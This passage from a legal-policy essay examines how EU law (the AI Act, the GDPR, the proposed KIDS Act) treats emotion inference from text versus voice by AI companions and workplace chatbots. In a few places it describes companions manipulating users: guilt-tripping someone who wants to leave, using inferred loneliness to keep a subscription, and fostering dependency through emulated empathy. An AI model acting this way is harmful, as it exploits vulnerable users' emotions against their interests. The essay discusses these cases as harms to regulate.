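| Ban on inferring emotions, Article 5(1)(f) | No | No | No on the Commission's reading; probably yes on the literal one |
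| High-risk as emotion recognition, Annex III point 1(c) | No | Yes, if inferring emotion from the voice is an intended purpose | No |
| High-risk as worker management, Annex III point 4(b) | No | No | Yes, if intended to monitor and evaluate staff |
| Emotion recognition notice, Article 50(3) | No | Yes, on the same condition as point 1(c); the app company probably owes it | No |
| Disclosure that it is AI, Article 50(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless obvious to the staff |
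| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Yes, if the thresholds are met | Yes, if the thresholds are met | Yes, if the thresholds are met |

The employer's chatbot may even be exempt from the duty to disclose that it is AI, which doesn't apply when this is obvious to the user. One of the European Commission's examples of an obvious case is an internal assistant, including for HR matters, used by trained staff who know it is AI. A wellbeing chatbot fits that example less well, since some of the people who turn to it will be in distress.

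Inferring emotions from voice also has greater legal consequences at work than at home. If the private companion starts inferring grief from the user's voice, its provider can keep selling it but faces high-risk duties from December 2027. The ban applies immediately if the employer's chatbot starts scoring stress from employees' voices, unless the employer has a genuine medical or safety reason. On the Commission's reading, the employer could score stress from employees' typed messages without breaking any of the Act's rules on emotion recognition.

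## Whether the law should depend on where an emotion inference comes from

A source-neutral rule would apply whenever a system draws a conclusion about a person's mind, whatever data the system used. It would treat an employer's stress score for a worker the same way whether the score came from typed messages or from the worker's voice.

The case for regulating emotion inference regardless of its source rests on three claims, each partly true: text can reveal as much about feelings as a face or a voice, the harm depends on how someone uses the inference, and no other law covers the inferences that the AI Act's biometric definition excludes.

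### How much text reveals

Text does not have to reveal much about emotion to be as informative as a face. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) makes a detailed case for source neutrality and cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They found that facial movements sometimes vary with emotion, but no particular expression reliably shows one emotion across people and situations.

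Words can also carry information that a face cannot. A camera might detect that a user is sad, but only her message would show that someone has left.

Language models are good at working out emotions from written descriptions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests based on short written scenarios. Some questions ask what the person described is probably feeling, and others ask how best to handle the situation. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

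Emotions are much easier to infer from these scenarios than from a real chat, because each scenario supplies the relevant facts and has an agreed answer. A companion's user may leave out important facts or type "I'm fine" when she isn't.

Older evidence from real messages is weaker, and it concerns personality. In a 2024 study that Horiuchi describes, Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 of a person's old Facebook posts and asked for personality scores. The scores had a mean correlation of .29 with people's own questionnaire answers, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. Today's models are far stronger, and a companion has months of private conversation to use, so .29 is a poor guide to what it can infer now.

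Neither study compares text with a face or voice for the same person at the same moment, so the claim that text reveals as much about emotion is unproven. The case for regulation depends only on the weaker claim that text reveals enough to matter, which seems safe to assume.

Emotion inferences can cause harm whether or not they are accurate, and Horiuchi separates harm from error and harm from success. If a user's son moves out and her AI companion records that her partner has left, it may spend weeks consoling her for a breakup that never happened. An employer that trusts a wrong stress score may pass over a healthy employee. With a correct inference, a company can identify when a user is lonely enough to pay for a subscription she was about to cancel.

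Better accuracy reduces the first kind of harm but can increase the second. The AI Act's high-risk duties on accuracy and testing would therefore help in the case of the son who moved out but do little for the lonely subscriber.

### The same score from two sources

To isolate the effect of the source, Horiuchi imagines an employer that receives a score classifying a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software computes the score either from brain signals recorded by a wearable device or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The trait, the accuracy range, the hiring decision and the time the employer keeps the score are the same in both cases. The applicant faces the same obstacle either way, yet a law about neural data might cover only the score from brain signals.

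Horiuchi chose brain signals because the article builds on UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology. Under this non-binding text, states should apply consistent ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states. The example fits the AI Act's problem fairly well if a microphone replaces the wearable device.

The example shows that the source of an emotion inference shouldn't matter when everything else is equal. But most of the disagreement is about how often everything else is equal, which the example can't show.

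Horiuchi's proposed rule has a three-part trigger:

- Technology produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, label or profile.
- Someone presents or uses it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or is psychologically disposed.
- It relates to a person whom someone could reasonably identify.

A provider couldn't avoid the rule by calling a mood score "engagement". The rule would not cover next-word prediction that attributes no mental state to a person, personalisation based only on people's stated choices or observed conduct, or research results that nobody can link to individuals. Nor would it cover a human's unaided judgement or raw bodily measurements. A spelling assistant, for example, would be exempt unless it turned someone's writing history into a depression profile.

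The label "sadness" in a companion's log and the saved note that the user is grieving both clearly meet all three conditions. A gentle reply with no label or note is harder to classify. The exclusion for next-word prediction seems to cover it, but Horiuchi also counts "adaptive states" and short-lived outputs that guide an immediate action. A model whose internal numbers shift towards sympathy arguably has an adaptive state. A legislator who adopted this trigger would need to decide whether such a reply counts, perhaps by asking, as with voice companions, whether the system records or displays the emotion.

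Meeting the trigger would not make a system illegal. Horiuchi sorts permitted uses into three tiers, with stricter duties where the stakes are higher. The hiring score falls in the top tier whatever its source, so the employer would need evidence that the score works for hiring, an independent review and a way for applicants to contest it. A companion that monitors mood continuously would be in at least the middle tier. Its provider would need explicit, renewable permission, limits on how long it keeps inferences, and a way for the user to pause them. These duties go well beyond the notice required by Article 50(3).

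The scheme also presumes some combinations to be unlawful, including covert inference of a "core attribute", such as mental health, to manipulate the person. The companion that tells a departing user she is abandoning it, as he abandoned her, might fall under this rule without anyone having to prove the significant harm that Article 5(1)(a) requires. But passing emotions don't count as core attributes, so the rule would protect her more clearly if the companion had inferred depression than if it had inferred temporary sadness. Horiuchi accepts that all these thresholds are provisional and untested.

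### Reasons to treat bodily signals differently

People can choose their words more easily than they can control their bodies. The user who typed "I'm fine" could delete her first attempts before sending the message, but she couldn't have hidden the tremble in her voice on a call. Cameras and microphones can also pick up bystanders who never agreed to take part, while a chatbot mostly processes what its user sends.

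People have more choice over what they write than over what their bodies reveal, but the difference is one of degree. Someone who mentions a bad night has chosen to share that fact. She hasn't necessarily chosen to share what software can infer from six months of such messages, and a good companion keeps inviting her to say more. An employee whose company requires her to use a chatbot has even less choice. The difference is therefore a better reason to add duties for bodily data than to exempt text from emotion rules.

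Horiuchi reaches a similar conclusion and adds duties where a device is invasive, closely integrated with the body or able to act on the person directly. But in the hiring example, Horiuchi adds no duties for ordinary non-invasive brain recording. That seems to give too little weight to how hard it is to withhold such signals.

A source-based rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether an app analyses sound, but almost any capable language model can infer sadness from text. If the EU deleted the word "biometric" from the definition of an emotion recognition system, providers and regulators would have to argue about whether nearly every chatbot has the purpose of inferring emotions.

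Deleting "biometric" from the definition could discourage crisis detection. Suppose a user's message suggests that she may hurt herself, and the companion flags the risk and gives her a helpline number. It has inferred an emotion or an intention, and most people would want it to. Under the changed definition, a provider that built this feature could face high-risk duties, while a provider that left it out might avoid them.

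Horiuchi's exclusions don't solve this, because a risk flag is the kind of personal label the trigger covers. The feature might even fall into the top tier, which includes systems whose mistakes could be serious and hard to reverse. Some testing is reasonable, since a crisis detector that misses crises is dangerous. But a source-neutral rule would need lighter requirements for crisis detection, as long as the provider didn't reuse the flags for anything else.

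### Recognising feelings and simulating empathy

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) raise a different objection in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*. They argue that discussions of emotional AI over-emphasise emotion recognition and neglect "emulated empathy", in which a chatbot behaves as if it understood and cared. They warn of dependency, over-reliance and an illusion of confidentiality, which users can develop even when they know they are talking to software.

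According to Teo and colleagues, this empathy can emerge without being designed, from a language model's ordinary sensitivity to context. Training on human feedback can strengthen it because people often reward supportive replies. They also stress that many users benefit from it, so the aim can't simply be to remove it.

This objection is persuasive for private companions. A companion that told every user "I missed you" could encourage dependency without inferring anything about them, and a source-neutral rule on inference wouldn't cover it. The objection is much weaker at work, where an employer's stress score harms workers without any show of empathy.

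Horiuchi considers a related alternative, regulating only harmful activities such as manipulation, the most serious rival to the proposal. Horiuchi replies that an inference can circulate before anyone uses it harmfully. A saved note about someone's grief can be wrong, be kept after it is needed or reach another company, and a rule against manipulation would not give the user a right to see or correct it. However, data protection law already gives users some of those rights.

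### What the GDPR covers

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note for the European Parliament's research service, but the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR may all apply. The GDPR comes closest to a source-neutral rule because it protects personal data whether it comes from voice recordings or typed text.

A companion's provider must tell users why it processes their data, on what legal basis and for how long. Users can request a copy of their data and have errors corrected. These rights should cover the saved note, since the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. The user could therefore find the word "grieving" in her file and object that it was her son who left.

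She would have to think of asking, though. The GDPR doesn't require a notification each time a system infers an emotion, and a privacy policy can describe the purpose as "personalising your experience", although a regulator may object that this is too vague. Teo and colleagues similarly complain that people can't tell when a system is inferring emotions, what it concludes or whether it is right.

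Inferring someone's mood will usually count as profiling, which the GDPR allows under certain conditions. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application would have such an effect, but a companion softening its tone almost certainly would not. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold emotional stability scores to employers might be covered, even if a manager formally rejected the applicant.

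Much stricter rules apply to health data. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court has interpreted this article broadly in three judgments:

- In *OT* (2022), it held that Article 9 covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. The case was about publishing the name of an official's partner, which can reveal sexual orientation.
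- In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even without a prescription and even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

If a medicine order is health data, a saved note that a user "seems depressed" very probably is too, even though it was inferred from typed words and may be wrong. A note that the user is grieving probably isn't, because grief is not an illness. A note that says "grieving, sleeping badly for three weeks" falls between these two cases. The GDPR therefore protects inferred emotions when they suggest something about health, but has no special category for emotions themselves.

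Even where Article 9 applies, the provider can ask for explicit consent. A lonely user may readily give it to an AI companion she regards as a friend, and Teo and colleagues worry that emotional attachment undermines consent in this way.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a separate omnibus on data rules. One would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. The proposal would not create a category for inferred emotions.

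### The fine on Replika's maker

The best-known enforcement case against an AI companion did not address these questions. In April 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the US company behind Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no effective age checks despite claiming to exclude minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

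The authority's emergency order of February 2023, which stopped Replika from processing Italian users' data, already mentioned the risks of influencing the mood of minors and emotionally fragile people. But the 2025 fine was for ordinary data protection failures that could also occur in an app that doesn't infer emotions. The fine shows that a regulator can act against a text companion without the AI Act, but it did not establish that inferring a user's mood from text requires special protection. A companion with a clear privacy notice, a valid legal basis and working age checks could have avoided those findings.

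### The proposed KIDS Act

A bill now before the EU's legislators deals with AI companions directly, but only to protect minors. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, is best known for its minimum age of 15 for opening social media accounts, but it also has design rules for chatbots. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that the proposal defines AI companions and general chatbots as new legal categories, protects everyone under 18 and applies wherever the provider is based.

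Under Article 14 of the proposal, companions accessible to minors must avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that this targets the design of the interaction, since messages that are harmless individually can together create dependency. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch, and all but very small providers would also have to monitor them afterwards. The same duties would apply to general-purpose chatbots.

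This is close to what Teo and colleagues want regulated, and it doesn't depend on biometric data. A companion that promised a lonely fourteen-year-old it would always be there could break the rule through typed messages alone.

According to Roeingh, Article 14 would also bar a companion from using information *or analysis* from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. If a fourteen-year-old typed "I haven't slept since he left", the companion could respond kindly that night but could not bring up her grief in a later conversation. If she had mentioned suicide, the safety exception would let it use that information later. For minors, the proposal would limit the most lasting form of emotion inference regardless of its source, but exempt the crisis cases that make a broader rule difficult.

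Dependency is hard to tell from attachment. Roeingh suggests warning signs, such as a bot that acts upset when a child leaves or draws the child away from other people, but notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to predict these effects before launch.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Commission is inviting comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*), and it needs the support of Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Even if they adopt it unchanged, its protections are written for minors, so an adult whose partner has just left would still depend mainly on the GDPR and on the AI Act's general rules on disclosure and manipulation.

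### Routes to a different rule

The quickest legislative route is Article 7 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission add high-risk uses to Annex III unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed, and it must fall within one of the annex's existing areas. Those areas include employment and education, so the Commission could add emotion inference from text at work or in schools. A companion used at home for friendship doesn't fit any of the areas, unless one stretches the meaning of "biometrics" to include typed words.

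Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need amending. By 2 August 2028, it must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether Article 50 should require transparency from more kinds of system. That review could lead to a new area for companions, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment to add it, as they would to change the definition in Article 3(39) or the ban in Article 5(1)(f).

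A small amendment could extend the Article 50(3) notice to any system that saves or displays an emotion inferred about an identifiable user, and make the provider responsible for giving that notice. Users would learn that the record exists, and chatbots that merely reply kindly would not be covered.

Lawmakers could also leave the AI Act unchanged and use consumer law. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) expects it to cover many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, considers existing EU rules insufficient for companions and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act. Consumer law would protect adults as well as children, and it suits cases where a company sells someone a subscription because she is lonely.

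Finally, the Court of Justice could change the legal position without new legislation. If an employee challenged a text-based stress score, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers it. The Court could adopt the literal reading of the ban. It could also hold that writing is a behavioural characteristic, which would make typed messages biometric data.

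However, the Court can only interpret the words lawmakers chose, so it could not add tiers or a lighter route for crisis detection. Its interpretations also normally apply from the date a law took effect, so a ruling that typed text is biometric could make an employer's past use of a text-based stress score illegal.
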